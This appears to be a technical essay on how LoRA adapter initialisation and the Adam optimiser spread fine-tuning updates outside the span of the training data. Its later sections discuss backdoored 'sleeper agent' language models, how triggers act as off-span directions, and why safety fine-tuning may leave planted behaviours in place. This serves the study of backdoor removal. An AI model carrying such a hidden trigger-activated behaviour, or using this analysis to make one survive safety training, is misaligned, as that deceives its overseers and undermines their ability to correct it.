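# How the starting values of a LoRA adapter let weight updates reach beyond the training data

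## Why ordinary fine-tuning changes a layer only along its training inputs

Fine-tuning takes a neural network already trained on a large, general dataset and trains it further, usually on a much smaller and more specialised one. Developers fine-tune language models to teach them a subject and to make them safe, for instance by training them on refusals and harmless replies. Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry of the network's weight matrices, which takes a lot of memory for large models. Many developers therefore use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, called the adapter.

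Besides memory use, the choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA affects how a layer responds to inputs unlike its training data. A weight matrix responds to inputs in thousands of different directions, and a fine-tuning dataset may contain some of these directions barely or not at all. Under the simplest training rule, full fine-tuning leaves the response to an absent direction unchanged. A LoRA adapter usually changes it, because half of the adapter starts as random numbers. That might matter for a behaviour that a model shows only when a rare cue appears in its input, since safety training may never include the cue. The difference between the two methods follows from simple algebra, but how much it affects such hidden behaviours is far less certain.

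### The gradient is an outer product

Most of the weights in a language model are in linear layers. A linear layer takes a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers and returns $y = Wx$, where the matrix $W$ has $d$ columns and one row for each number in $y$. The vector $x$ is the network's internal representation of one token (a word or piece of a word) at that layer, so every layer receives hundreds of these vectors from a single training text.

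Training scores the network's answers with a number, the loss $L$, and tries to lower it. Write $\delta_i = \partial L / \partial y_i$ for the sensitivity of the loss to the layer's $i$-th output. Since $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij} x_j$, the weight $W_{ij}$ affects the loss only through $y_i$, and the chain rule gives $\partial L / \partial W_{ij} = \delta_i x_j$. For the whole matrix that is

$$\nabla_W L = \delta x^\top,$$

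the outer product of the output error $\delta$ and the input $x$. Every row of the gradient is a copy of $x$ multiplied by one number.

Plain gradient descent takes steps proportional to the gradient. With step size $\eta$, the total change after $T$ input vectors is

$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t x_t^\top .$$

Each row of $\Delta W$ is a weighted sum of the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_T$. It therefore lies in the data span, meaning the set of all linear combinations of the vectors that the layer received during fine-tuning. Now take an off-span direction $v$, one that is orthogonal to all of them. Its response changes by

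$$\Delta W v = -\eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t \,(x_t \cdot v) = 0 .$$

Ordinary fine-tuning changes a layer only along its training inputs, regardless of the labels, the loss function or the number of steps. Suppose the only input is $x = (3,1,0)$ and the error is $\delta = (2,-1)$. The gradient has rows $(6,2,0)$ and $(-3,-1,0)$, which are both multiples of $x$. The direction $v = (1,-3,0)$ is orthogonal to $x$, so multiplying the gradient by $v$ gives $6-6=0$ and $-3+3=0$. Training on $x$ therefore never changes the layer's response to $v$, even after a million steps.

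*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) already used this observation for linear models, where weights that start at zero and follow stochastic gradient descent end up in the span of the data points. Fine-tuning does not start from zero, so the argument confines only the change in the weights to the span. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, pointed out that momentum makes no difference, because a method that only adds up gradients and earlier iterates also stays in the span.

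Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, extended the result to deep networks. It holds for batches of examples and for any fully connected layer, including with non-linear units and cross-entropy loss; only the formula for $\delta$ changes. In convolutional layers, small patches of the image take the place of $x$. They used the result to counter catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old skills while it learns new ones. After each task, their method records the main directions of the layer's inputs. During later tasks, it subtracts the part of each gradient that lies along those directions, so the layer's response to the old inputs stays nearly the same. The technique remains in use, for example in *Task-Agnostic Federated Continual Learning via Replay-Free Gradient Projection* (2025). It deliberately protects old skills in the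 way that ordinary fine-tuning accidentally protects directions outside the span of its training inputs. This protection would apply to an unwanted behaviour as much as to a useful one.

### Where the result stops

The proof covers only a single layer, so a network's answer on an off-span input can change even though the first layer's response to it does not. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a two-layer linear network, in which the first layer computes features and the second (the head) turns them into an answer. Fine-tuning changes the features of the training inputs but not those of off-span inputs, as the outer product implies. The head adapts to the changed features and then handles the unchanged ones badly.

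Changing an earlier layer also changes the vector that reaches a later layer, and each layer has its own data span. In experiments with real networks, Kumar and colleagues found that the features of unfamiliar images changed less than those of familiar ones, but they did change. Over ten datasets with shifted test data, full fine-tuning scored on average 7% lower on the shifted data than training the head alone, although it scored 2% higher on data like the training set.

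The proof also doesn't cover trainable biases or weight decay. Some layers add a trainable bias vector to $Wx$, and changing it shifts the output for every input. Weight decay shrinks all of $W$ slightly at each step, which also shrinks the layer's response to off-span inputs. This shrinkage is usually tiny. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a decay coefficient of 0.01 and 10,000 steps, it totals about 0.1%.

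A more serious problem is that the training inputs may span the layer's entire input space. Llama models, a widely used family of open language models, generally have a width of more than 4,096 (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2024, *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*). Fine-tuning on 1,000 texts of 500 tokens each sends half a million vectors through a layer of that width. Nothing forces these vectors into a smaller subspace, so probably no direction is orthogonal to all of them.

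What survives is a graded version. The formula for $\Delta W v$ weights each error by the overlap $x_t \cdot v$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a ceiling:

$$\|\Delta W v\| \;\le\; \eta \,\Big(\sum_t \|\delta_t\|^2\Big)^{1/2} \Big(\sum_t (x_t \cdot v)^2\Big)^{1/2} .$$

The last factor measures how strongly the data contain $v$. If the inputs carry a thousandth as much along $v$ as along some other direction, the upper limit on the change along $v$ is a thousand times lower for the same errors. The actual change can be smaller still when errors of opposite sign cancel. Saha and colleagues also account for how strongly the data contain each direction, by keeping the smallest set of directions that captures a chosen share of the inputs' total squared size. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) arrives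 at the same overlap through the neural tangent kernel, a function that describes how far a training step on one input moves the output on another. For the first layer under full fine-tuning, the kernel is the inner product of the two inputs.

A low limit on how far the weights move can rise over a long run, because errors keep adding up. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough fine-tuning on clean data removes a planted behaviour whenever the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction of weight space. For a linear model with squared error, the loss is strongly convex only if the inputs cover every direction, so the theorem plausibly describes the case in which no direction lies outside the inputs' span. Even then, removal can take a lot of fine-tuning, because the error along a direction in that linear model shrinks at a rate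 proportional to the square of the data's strength there. A direction in which the data is a thousand times weaker takes about a million times as many steps.

### Adam leaves the span even without an adapter

People usually fine-tune language models with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so weights with large and small gradients move by similar amounts. On the first step, this ratio is just the gradient's sign, and each weight moves up or down by the learning rate $\eta$. In its analysis, *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) treats every Adam step this way, as sign descent, which is a useful simplification for later steps.

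For the earlier input $x = (3,1,0)$, the gradient's rows are multiples of $x$, but the rows of Adam's sign-like step are multiples of $(1,1,0)$. The vector $v = (1,-3,0)$ is orthogonal to $x$ and never appeared in the data, yet its inner product with $(1,1,0)$ is $-2$, so the step changes the layer's response to $v$. The inner product of $(1,1,0)$ with $x$ is 4, and $x$ and $v$ have the same length, so the response to $v$ moves half as far as the response to $x$, in the opposite direction. The weights on the third coordinate don't change, because $x$ is zero there and so is the gradient. Adam's leakage therefore depends on how the data sit relative to the coordinate axes, which has no effect on plain gradient descent.

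The movement outside the span of the training inputs remains at the end of training. Wilson and colleagues prove that, under a certain condition on the data, Adam and two related optimisers started from zero converge to a solution proportional to $\mathrm{sign}(X^\top y)$, where the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $y$ holds the labels. A single example always meets the condition. With input $(3,1,0)$ and label 1, Adam ends at $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, 0)$ and plain gradient descent at $(0.3, 0.1, 0)$. Both fit the example perfectly, but on $v$ Adam's solution gives $-0.5$ and gradient descent's gives 0. *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) reports a similar result in a broader setting. For methods whose rescaling settles fast enough, the error inside the span goes to zero, while the error outside it grows and then levels off.

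We can roughly estimate the size of this effect in a wide layer for a single input whose coordinates look like independent draws from a bell curve. The cosine between such a vector and its sign pattern is about $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8$, so roughly 36% of the step's squared length falls outside the input's direction. In a layer of width 4,096, that share is spread over 4,095 other directions, and the component along any one of them is about 1% as long as the step. Real activations are less tidy, and steps accumulate, so the estimate shows only that the part outside the input's direction is large in total and small in each direction.

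Adam can move a row of weights out of a subspace because it scales the row's coordinates unevenly. *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) bounds the part of an Adam step that leaves a plane by how uneven the per-coordinate scaling is, and the bound falls to zero when the scaling is uniform. *Subspace Networks* (2025) modifies AdamW (Adam with weight decay) to use one scale for each row, which prevents the problem because multiplying a whole row by a number keeps it in the same subspace.

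Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, measured how much of the weight change in a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, entered directions they were trying to protect. These were the leading 99% of each weight matrix's singular directions, along which the matrix acts most strongly. They trained for 60 Adam steps on eight examples. With no constraint, 98% of the weight change entered protected directions. When they removed the protected part of each gradient before passing it to Adam, 69% of the final change still did. The leak disappeared only when they removed the protected part of the change that Adam produced, which shows that Adam's processing of the gradients caused it. The 69% figure doesn't estimate how much of Adam's change falls outside the span of a dataset, because the protected directions came from the weights rather than from data, and the unprotected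 space was so small that an arbitrary change would have fallen almost entirely outside it.

This matters for comparisons with LoRA, because full fine-tuning as people practise it also changes the layer outside the span of its training inputs. With plain gradient descent, that change would be exactly zero.

### LoRA adapters and dormant behaviours

A LoRA adapter replaces the free change $\Delta W$ with a product of two thin matrices. If $W_0$ is the original weight matrix, the adapted layer computes

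$$y = (W_0 + sBA)\,x, \qquad s = \alpha / r .$$

Here $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns and maps the layer's input to $r$ numbers. $B$ has $r$ columns and one row per output, and maps those numbers to the layer's output. The rank $r$ is the maximum number of input directions the adapter can respond to. The developer picks the constant $\alpha$, and $s$ scales the whole addition. Hayou and colleagues say that ranks for Llama models typically range from 4 to 64. For a square matrix of width 4,096, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter trains 131,072, less than 1% as many.

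Training should begin from the original model, so $BA$ has to start at zero. But $A$ and $B$ cannot both start at zero, because the gradient of each has the other as a factor, so neither would ever change. By default, $B$ starts at zero and $A$ starts random, so even before training, the rows of $A$ have components outside the span of the training inputs.

A dormant behaviour is one that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. The trigger may be a rare word, a fixed sentence or some feature of the situation. Security researchers usually call such a behaviour a backdoor when an attacker has planted it. Safety researchers have also planted some in language models ("sleeper agents") to see whether safety training removes them. The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the behaviour appears. Researchers report it alongside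 clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on inputs without the trigger.

Measuring accuracy on clean data does little to reveal a backdoor. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) studies a simple, exactly solvable classifier. The attacker takes a small fraction $\pi$ of one class, shifts those examples along a fixed direction and gives them the wrong label. This lowers clean accuracy by an amount of order $\pi^2$, so poisoning 1% of the class loses on the order of one correct answer in ten thousand. In this model, the natural direction for a hidden trigger is orthogonal to the signal that separates the classes (after an adjustment for the noise), because a clean classifier would already react to a shift in any other direction.

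The link to the data span is now short. Write a triggered input to some layer as $x + cv$, where $x$ is the ordinary part, $v$ the direction that the trigger adds and $c$ its strength. After fine-tuning, the layer returns

$$W_0 x + \Delta W x + c\,W_0 v + c\,\Delta W v .$$

Safety data without the trigger never produce an error signal for a bad triggered answer, so any change in that behaviour is a side effect of training on something else. If $v$ lies outside the span of the training inputs and the optimiser is plain gradient descent, the last term is zero and the trigger's contribution $c\,W_0 v$ stays the same. The behaviour can still fade, because $\Delta W x$ does change and may outweigh that contribution. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, call this route task dominance. However, *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports that fine-tuning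 on clean examples often leaves a model stuck in a region where the planted behaviour still works. An unchanged direction outside the span would produce that result, but so would other causes.

There is little evidence on whether real triggers point outside the span of the training inputs. Researchers commonly estimate a trigger direction as the normalised difference between average activations with and without the trigger, as *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) does. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) also makes the direction orthogonal to the average ordinary activation. The method imposes this orthogonality, and only to one vector, so we learn little about how the direction relates to the rest of the span. The paper's more informative result is that the backdoor direction overlaps with the directions that mediate refusal, so deleting it harms the model's refusals.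 Safety data contain many requests that a model should refuse, so at least part of this trigger direction probably lies well inside the span of such data.

Other work suggests the opposite. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) builds a detector on the working hypothesis that trigger features tend to be orthogonal to a class's own features. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) compares the weight changes from poisoned and harmless fine-tuning. Most of their directions lie within 30 degrees of each other, but a few poisoned directions are more than 70 degrees from every harmless one. This is indirect evidence about activations, since it concerns weight changes. It seems most likely that $v$ has one part in the span of the training inputs, which ordinary fine-tuning changes, and another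 along directions that are weak or absent in those inputs, which it mostly leaves alone.

Even a large change along $v$ need not remove a planted behaviour. The term $c\,\Delta W v$ can oppose the trigger's contribution, reinforce it or push the output in an irrelevant direction, and without triggered examples no error signal favours opposing it. Luong and Chen, drawing on earlier experiments, say that full fine-tuning on clean data partly erases planted behaviours, while LoRA often leaves them in place. From the span argument alone, one might expect LoRA to disturb them more than full fine-tuning does.

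## The default adapter: random A and zero B

By default, $A$ starts with random values and $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted layer initially gives exactly the same outputs as the original. But after one training step, its outputs have usually changed even for inputs that have nothing in common with the training data.

### The first training step

Take one training input $x$ with output error $\delta$, and write $G = \delta x^\top$ for the gradient that full fine-tuning would follow. The chain rule gives the gradients of the adapter's two matrices:

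$$\nabla_B L = s\,G A^\top = s\,\delta\,(Ax)^\top, \qquad \nabla_A L = s\,B^\top G = s\,(B^\top \delta)\,x^\top .$$

Hao, Cao and Mou (2024), in *FLORA*, derive the same pair with $s = 1$. Since $B$ starts at zero, the gradient of $A$ is zero too, and the first step leaves $A$ at its random starting value $A_0$. It begins to move only once $B$ is non-zero, as *SOS-LoRA* (2026) points out. $B$ moves immediately, to

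$$B_1 = -\eta s\,\delta\,(A_0 x)^\top .$$

The layer's weights therefore change by

$$sB_1A_0 = -\eta s^2\,\delta\, x^\top A_0^\top A_0 ,$$

whereas full fine-tuning would change them by $-\eta\,\delta x^\top$. Both steps push the layer's output along $\delta$, but they do so for different inputs. Under full fine-tuning, the push on an input $z$ is proportional to $x \cdot z$, which is zero if $z$ is orthogonal to $x$. With the adapter, it is proportional to $(A_0x)\cdot(A_0z)$. Here $A_0$ squeezes thousands of dimensions into $r$ of them, and two orthogonal vectors rarely stay orthogonal when that happens.

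A case with three input dimensions shows the difference. Let $r = 1$, $s = 1$, $A_0 = (0.5,\ 0.4,\ -0.3)$ and $x = (1,0,0)$. Then $A_0x = 0.5$, and the two updates are

$$\text{full fine-tuning: } -\eta\,\delta\,(1,\ 0,\ 0), \qquad \text{adapter: } -\eta\,\delta\,(0.25,\ 0.2,\ -0.15).$$

Only the first axis appears in the data, but the adapter also changes the response to the second axis, in the same direction as the response to $x$ and at 80% of its strength. It changes the response to the third axis in the opposite direction, at 60%. These two changes come from the randomly generated values 0.4 and $-0.3$, not from the training example.

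If the developer freezes $A$ and trains only $B$, every later step has the same form. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) therefore describes LoRA with a frozen $A$ as full fine-tuning in which a fixed random matrix, $s^2A_0^\top A_0$, multiplies every gradient. If $A$ also trains, the formula is only an approximation because it omits the product $\Delta B\,\Delta A$, where $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$ are the changes in the two matrices. Hao and colleagues show that this product is small when the learning rate is small. In their test on a small image classifier, training only $B$ gave results close to those of ordinary LoRA.

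### Why training never corrects the random part

For off-span directions we don't need the approximation. Under plain gradient descent, each step changes $A$ by

$$A_{t+1} - A_t = -\eta s\,(B_t^\top \delta_t)\,x_t^\top ,$$

and every row of this change is a multiple of the training input $x_t$. This is the same outer product that keeps full fine-tuning inside the data span, except that here it applies to $A$ instead of $W$. If $v$ is orthogonal to all the training inputs, then $x_t^\top v = 0$ at every step, and so

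$$A_t v = A_0 v \quad \text{for every } t.$$

The adapter's contribution to the response along $v$ was $sB_0A_0v$ at the start and is $sB_tA_tv = sB_tA_0v$ after $t$ steps. The off-span change is the difference:

$$\boxed{\,s\,(B_t - B_0)\,A_0 v\,}$$

With the default start, $B_0 = 0$, so this reduces to $sB_tA_0v$. The rule holds for any rank, loss function, batch size or number of steps, with or without momentum.

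The adapter therefore leaves the response along $v$ unchanged whenever $A_0v = 0$. In the toy example, $v = (0,3,4)$ is such a direction, since $0.4 \times 3 - 0.3 \times 4 = 0$. Along this direction, the adapter behaves like full fine-tuning however long training lasts. $A_0v = 0$ holds for every off-span direction only if every row of $A_0$ lies in the data span. A random $A_0$ practically never meets this condition unless the data span is the whole input space.

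If the data cover the whole space, no direction is strictly off-span, but a graded version of the result still holds, as it does for full fine-tuning. The difference between $A_tv$ and $A_0v$ is a sum of terms that are each proportional to the overlap $x_t \cdot v$. If the data contain $v$ only faintly, full fine-tuning changes the response along $v$ slowly, and $A_tv$ stays close to its random starting value for just as long. The faintness of $v$ doesn't slow the growth of $B_t$, because strongly represented inputs drive it.

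Weight decay does not remove the random part either. With a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and a decay coefficient of 0.01, 10,000 steps multiply $A_0v$ by $(1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99$. Halving it would take about 690,000 steps. Adam is a more serious exception, because it moves the rows of $A$ outside the data span just as it moves the rows of $W$.

*LoRAtorio* (2025), a method for combining several adapters, seems to start from the opposite expectation. It argues that an adapter barely affects inputs orthogonal to the rows of $A$ and that these inputs are often unlike the training data, so a small difference between the adapted and original outputs indicates an unfamiliar input. The first claim is correct. In a layer of width 4,096 with a rank-16 adapter and a single training direction, at least 4,079 of the 4,095 off-span dimensions satisfy $A_0v = 0$ exactly.

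But a typical direction is a mixture of those dimensions and the remaining 16. Before training, an average of only 16/4,096 of the squared length of either $x$ or an unfamiliar direction $v$ lies along the rows of $A_0$. Training then increases $B$ until this small part of $x$ produces a useful change in the output, which also amplifies the small part of $v$. The adapter can become less responsive to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones only if $A$ moves towards the data, or if $B$ responds to the numbers that $A_0$ produces for $x$ and not to those it produces for $v$. The second mechanism works even when $A$ is frozen, and it determines the size of the off-span change.

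### The size of the off-span change

Suppose that the entries of $A_0$ are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, that $A$ is frozen, and that the data contain a single direction $x$. Let $v$ be an off-span direction, with $x$ and $v$ both of length 1. For these two directions, $B$ receives the inputs $a = A_0x$ and $b = A_0v$, each a list of $r$ numbers. After any number of training steps, $B = ua^\top$ for some output vector $u$, so the responses to $x$ and $v$ have both changed along $u$, in proportion to $a \cdot a$ and $a \cdot b$ respectively.

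Because $x$ and $v$ are orthogonal, $a$ and $b$ are statistically independent. The trained effect $a \cdot a$ is a sum of $r$ squares and averages $r\sigma^2$. The off-span effect $a \cdot b$ is a sum of $r$ products, each equally likely to be positive or negative. Its mean is zero, its variance is $r\sigma^4$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{r}\,\sigma^2$. Relative to the average trained effect, the off-span change therefore has

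$$\text{mean } 0, \qquad \text{standard deviation } \frac{\sqrt{r}\,\sigma^2}{r\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt r}.$$

This ratio is 0.25 at rank 16 and 0.125 at rank 64. Comparing each draw with its own trained effect instead of the average gives $1/\sqrt{r-2}$, or 0.27 at rank 16. At that rank, a direction that never appeared in the data typically changes by about a quarter as much as the trained direction, and about 6% of such directions change by more than half as much.

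Malekmohammadi and Farnadi (2024), in *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching*, reach the same figure by treating the difference between LoRA's gradient and the full gradient as noise. For Gaussian entries of variance $1/r$, they show that a gradient row $q$ receives noise with mean zero and a variance of about $\|q\|^2/r$ in each direction. They also measured the distance between the weights after one step of LoRA and one step of full fine-tuning in GPT-2, a small language model. This distance shrank as the rank rose and was largest in layers with large gradients, which matches the theory. It also includes errors along the training inputs, so it doesn't isolate the off-span part.

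Sources disagree about the variance of the starting entries, but this hardly matters for the ratio. Malekmohammadi and Farnadi call a variance of $1/r$ common practice, whereas *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the default as $1/d$, which is 256 times smaller at width 4,096 and rank 16. The PEFT library draws the entries uniformly between $-1/\sqrt d$ and $1/\sqrt d$, for a variance of $1/(3d)$. Malekmohammadi and Farnadi note that with such small entries, the random term almost cancels the gradient and training is slow. But a smaller $\sigma$ shrinks the trained and off-span effects equally, so their ratio stays the same. Raising the learning rate to compensate enlarges both again. In Malekmohammadi and Farnadi's experiments, the learning rate was fifty times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning.

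The update is about a quarter as large along a typical off-span direction as it is along $x$, but there are thousands of off-span directions. In the update $\delta\, x^\top A_0^\top A_0$, the share of the squared size that lies along $x$ is about $r/(r+d-1)$. At $d = 4096$ and $r = 16$ that is 0.4%, so about 99.6% lies off-span.

| Rank at width 4,096 | Typical change in one off-span direction, relative to the trained effect | Share of the update's squared size off-span |
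|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 99.9% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 99.6% |
| 64 | 0.125 | 98.5% |

Measured by raw weights, the adapter is almost entirely random, as the 99.6% figure suggests. For behaviour, 0.25 is the more useful figure, because an input adds one particular vector to the layer, not all 4,095 off-span directions at once. The off-span parts combine in one direction, and the response along it changes about 16 times as much as the response to $x$. But this direction depends on the random numbers in $A_0$, and a trigger chosen without knowing them is extremely unlikely to lie near it.

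### When the data contain several directions

A real dataset teaches a layer more than one thing. Keep $A$ frozen and add up all the gradients of the training run. Singular value decomposition splits this sum into pairs of output and input directions with strengths $g_1, g_2, \dots$:

$$\sum_t \delta_t x_t^\top = \sum_i g_i\, u_i w_i^\top .$$

All the input directions $w_i$ lie in the data span. The response along $v$ changes by

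$$-\eta s^2 \sum_i g_i\, u_i\, \big(A_0w_i \cdot A_0v\big),$$

so every lesson contributes its own output direction $u_i$, multiplied by its own random number. If we take the strengths as given, these contributions add like the sides of a right-angled triangle. Compared with the trained effect of lesson $j$, the typical off-span change is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt r}\,\cdot\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}}{g_j}.$$

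With $k$ equally strong lessons, this ratio is $\sqrt{k/r}$. Sixteen equal lessons in a rank-16 adapter would disturb an off-span direction about as much as each lesson changes its own input. If each lesson is instead half as strong as the previous one, the first dominates the sum, and the disturbance is 0.29 times the strongest trained effect.

The lessons also interfere with one another because $A_0w_i$ and $A_0w_j$ are not orthogonal either. For this reason, *LoRA-GA²* (2026) judges a starting matrix by how well $A_0^\top A_0$ preserves the main gradient directions, and notes that a random matrix does so only by chance. Later training steps can correct interference between lessons because it raises the loss, but they don't correct interference along $v$, which leaves the loss unchanged.

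Adapters probably behave more like the case with a few strong lessons than the case with many equal ones. In *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 Small with rank-128 adapters and measured how each step changed the weights. With AdamW, the change included nearly all 256 possible directions, but a few accounted for most of its size. This supports the assumption only loosely, because the measurements cover single steps rather than whole training runs, and AdamW rather than plain gradient descent.

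### Orthonormal rows

One might expect a tidier random matrix to leak less. The usual candidate has orthonormal rows, meaning that each row has length 1 and is orthogonal to the others. In that case $A_0^\top A_0$ is a projection: it keeps the part of an input that lies along the rows and deletes the rest. For a randomly oriented set of $r$ such rows, the typical off-span change becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - r/d}{r}}$$

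times the average trained effect, up to a tiny correction. At width 4,096 and rank 16 this is 0.2495 instead of 0.25, and 99.6% of the update's squared size still lies off-span. Orthonormality barely helps because independent random rows in such a wide layer are already almost orthogonal. The leakage comes from the orientation of the rows relative to the data, which is still random.

Making the rows of an existing $A$ orthonormal doesn't change which directions it protects either, because the old and new matrices give zero for the same vectors $v$. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026) proves that one can replace $A$ by an orthonormal basis of its row space and adjust $B$ to keep $BA$ the same. Only the later training of $B$ differs, because its gradient depends on the lengths of $A$'s rows and the angles between them.

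Zhang and colleagues nevertheless argue that orthonormal rows bring LoRA as close as possible to full fine-tuning. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model earns a reward for answers that a program can check. If $T$ is the number of steps and the learning rate is small, they prove

$$\frac1T\,\big\|W_T^{\text{LoRA}} - W_T^{\text{full}}\big\|_F \;\le\; M\eta\,\Gamma_T\,\big\|I - A_0^\top A_0\big\|_2 + O(\eta^2),$$

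where $M$ caps the size of the gradient and $\Gamma_T$ does not depend on the starting values. The last norm is the largest factor by which $I - A_0^\top A_0$ can stretch a vector. It can't be less than 1, since the adapter has fewer rows than the layer has inputs, so some vector satisfies $A_0v = 0$ and passes through unchanged. Orthonormal rows reach this minimum.

The theorem gives less support to orthonormal rows than it seems to, because it minimises an upper limit on the gap rather than the gap itself, and many other matrices reach the same minimum. One of them is $A_0 = 0, which would stop the adapter from learning anything, since $B$ also starts at zero. The Gaussian default with variance $1/d$ almost certainly reaches it as well. At width 1,536 and rank 16, the relevant stretching factors of $A_0^\top A_0$ lie between roughly 0.8 and 1.2, so the norm is exactly 1. In the experiments,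 a 1.5-billion-parameter model did better on most of five mathematics benchmarks with either of two orthonormal starts that ignored the pretrained weights than with standard LoRA. But the bound doesn't explain that advantage, and mathematics scores don't measure what happens in off-span directions.

They also show that, with orthonormal rows and $s = 1$, LoRA's first update is never larger than that of full fine-tuning at the same learning rate. For a random orientation and one training input, it is typically $\sqrt{r/d}$ times as large, or one sixteenth in the running example, and its component along $x$ is only one sixteenth of its own length. The adapter therefore needs a larger learning rate or many more steps to learn the same thing, and its off-span changes grow as it learns.

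A developer can get the same effect by correcting the gradient. *LoRA-FA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) freezes $A$ and rescales the gradient of $B$ so that the weight change is as close as possible to the full gradient. This turns $s^2A_0^\top A_0$ into the projection onto the row space of $A_0$. On six language-understanding tasks, a RoBERTa-base model trained this way averaged 87.5, against 87.3 for full fine-tuning and 81.9 for their standard LoRA baseline. These results suggest that a fixed random set of rows can be enough to learn a task well. *CARE-LoRA* (2026) points out a limitation of this approach, which is that the starting value of a frozen $A$ fixes the $r$-dimensional subspace that contains every later update.

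### Averaging over fresh random matrices

The off-span change averages to zero over random draws of $A_0$. For Gaussian entries, the average of $A_0^\top A_0$ is $r\sigma^2$ times the identity matrix, so the average LoRA update is a rescaled full fine-tuning update, which has no off-span part. A single training run uses only one draw of $A_0$, so its off-span change is not averaged away.

Hao and colleagues built an optimiser, Flora, on this observation. It compresses the gradient with a random matrix, as LoRA does implicitly, but regularly draws a new one and applies the decompressed result directly to $W$. They stress that simply replacing $A$ during ordinary LoRA training doesn't work, because $B$ was trained with the old one. If $N$ fresh matrices each contribute an equal share of the same learned change, their random parts partly cancel, and the typical off-span change falls from $1/\sqrt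 r$ to $1/\sqrt{rN}$ of the trained effect. At rank 16, a hundred matrices would reduce it from 25% to 2.5%.

Flora comes much closer than LoRA to the results of ordinary training. In a German-to-English translation test with a small GPT-2 model at rank 256, Flora scored 25.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. LoRA scored 13.4, and the same procedure with uncompressed gradients scored 24.9. These scores don't show how much of the improvement comes from cancelling random parts. Using fresh matrices also lets the total update span more than $r$ directions, which alone might explain most of the difference.

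### Two opposed predictions for dormant behaviours

If a trigger adds an off-span part $cv$ to a layer's input, plain full fine-tuning on safety data leaves its contribution $c\,W_0v$ unchanged. With a default adapter, the contribution becomes

$$c\,W_0v + c\,s\,B_tA_0v .$$

This much is algebra. Whether the extra term weakens the behaviour is a matter of inference, and the same formula supports two opposed predictions.

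According to the first, the adapter should not systematically remove a dormant behaviour. Each column of $B_t$ is a weighted sum of the output errors $\delta_t$ from training, so the adapter can respond to the trigger only with output directions it learned from the safety data. If training on those data made the layer push towards refusal, the trigger direction adds some of the same push or its reverse, depending on the random numbers in $A_0$.

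Under a Gaussian start, the disturbance is as likely to strengthen the behaviour as to weaken it, at least to first order. In the first adapted layer, the inputs don't depend on any adapter, so reversing the sign of the off-span part of $A_0$ leaves the layer's outputs on all the training data unchanged. Plain gradient descent then produces the same $B_t$, but the response along $v$ changes by exactly the opposite amount. Both versions of $A_0$ are equally likely, so neither direction of change is favoured. This symmetry is only approximate in later layers, because backpropagation passes errors through $A$ to the earlier adapters, which then alter the later layer's inputs.

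The disturbance is also small compared with the direct effect of training on the safety data. If the trigger's part of the input, $v$, is as long as the ordinary part, $x$, a rank-16 adapter with one strong lesson has its full trained effect through $x$ and a random effect about a quarter as large, in either direction, through $v$. Safety training may well suppress the behaviour through $x$, which is the task dominance that Luong and Chen describe, but full fine-tuning does the same. The random part matters even less over many layers. If a hundred adapters contributed equally and independently, with a trained effect of one unit each, their trained effects would total 100 units and their random effects would typically total 2.5.

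Some experimental evidence supports the idea that adapters reuse a few output directions. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined the vectors that a trained LoRA layer added on the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The cosine similarity between almost any two of these 40 vectors had an absolute value close to 1, so the layer was adding multiples of a single vector even on text far from its training data. The histogram of these similarities omits one task, Risk Backdoor. The Trafalgar passage surely shares many input directions with the training text, so the result applies to unfamiliar text rather than specifically to input directions outside the span of the training data.

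The second prediction is that a random disturbance can break a delicate mechanism whatever its sign. A behaviour may depend on several components that each have to respond within a narrow range, so pushing one too high is as harmful as pushing it too low. For example, one layer may detect the cue while another needs a signal of a particular strength. If each component tolerates a disturbance of up to one standard deviation in either direction, it keeps working 68% of the time, and three independent components all keep working only 32% of the time.

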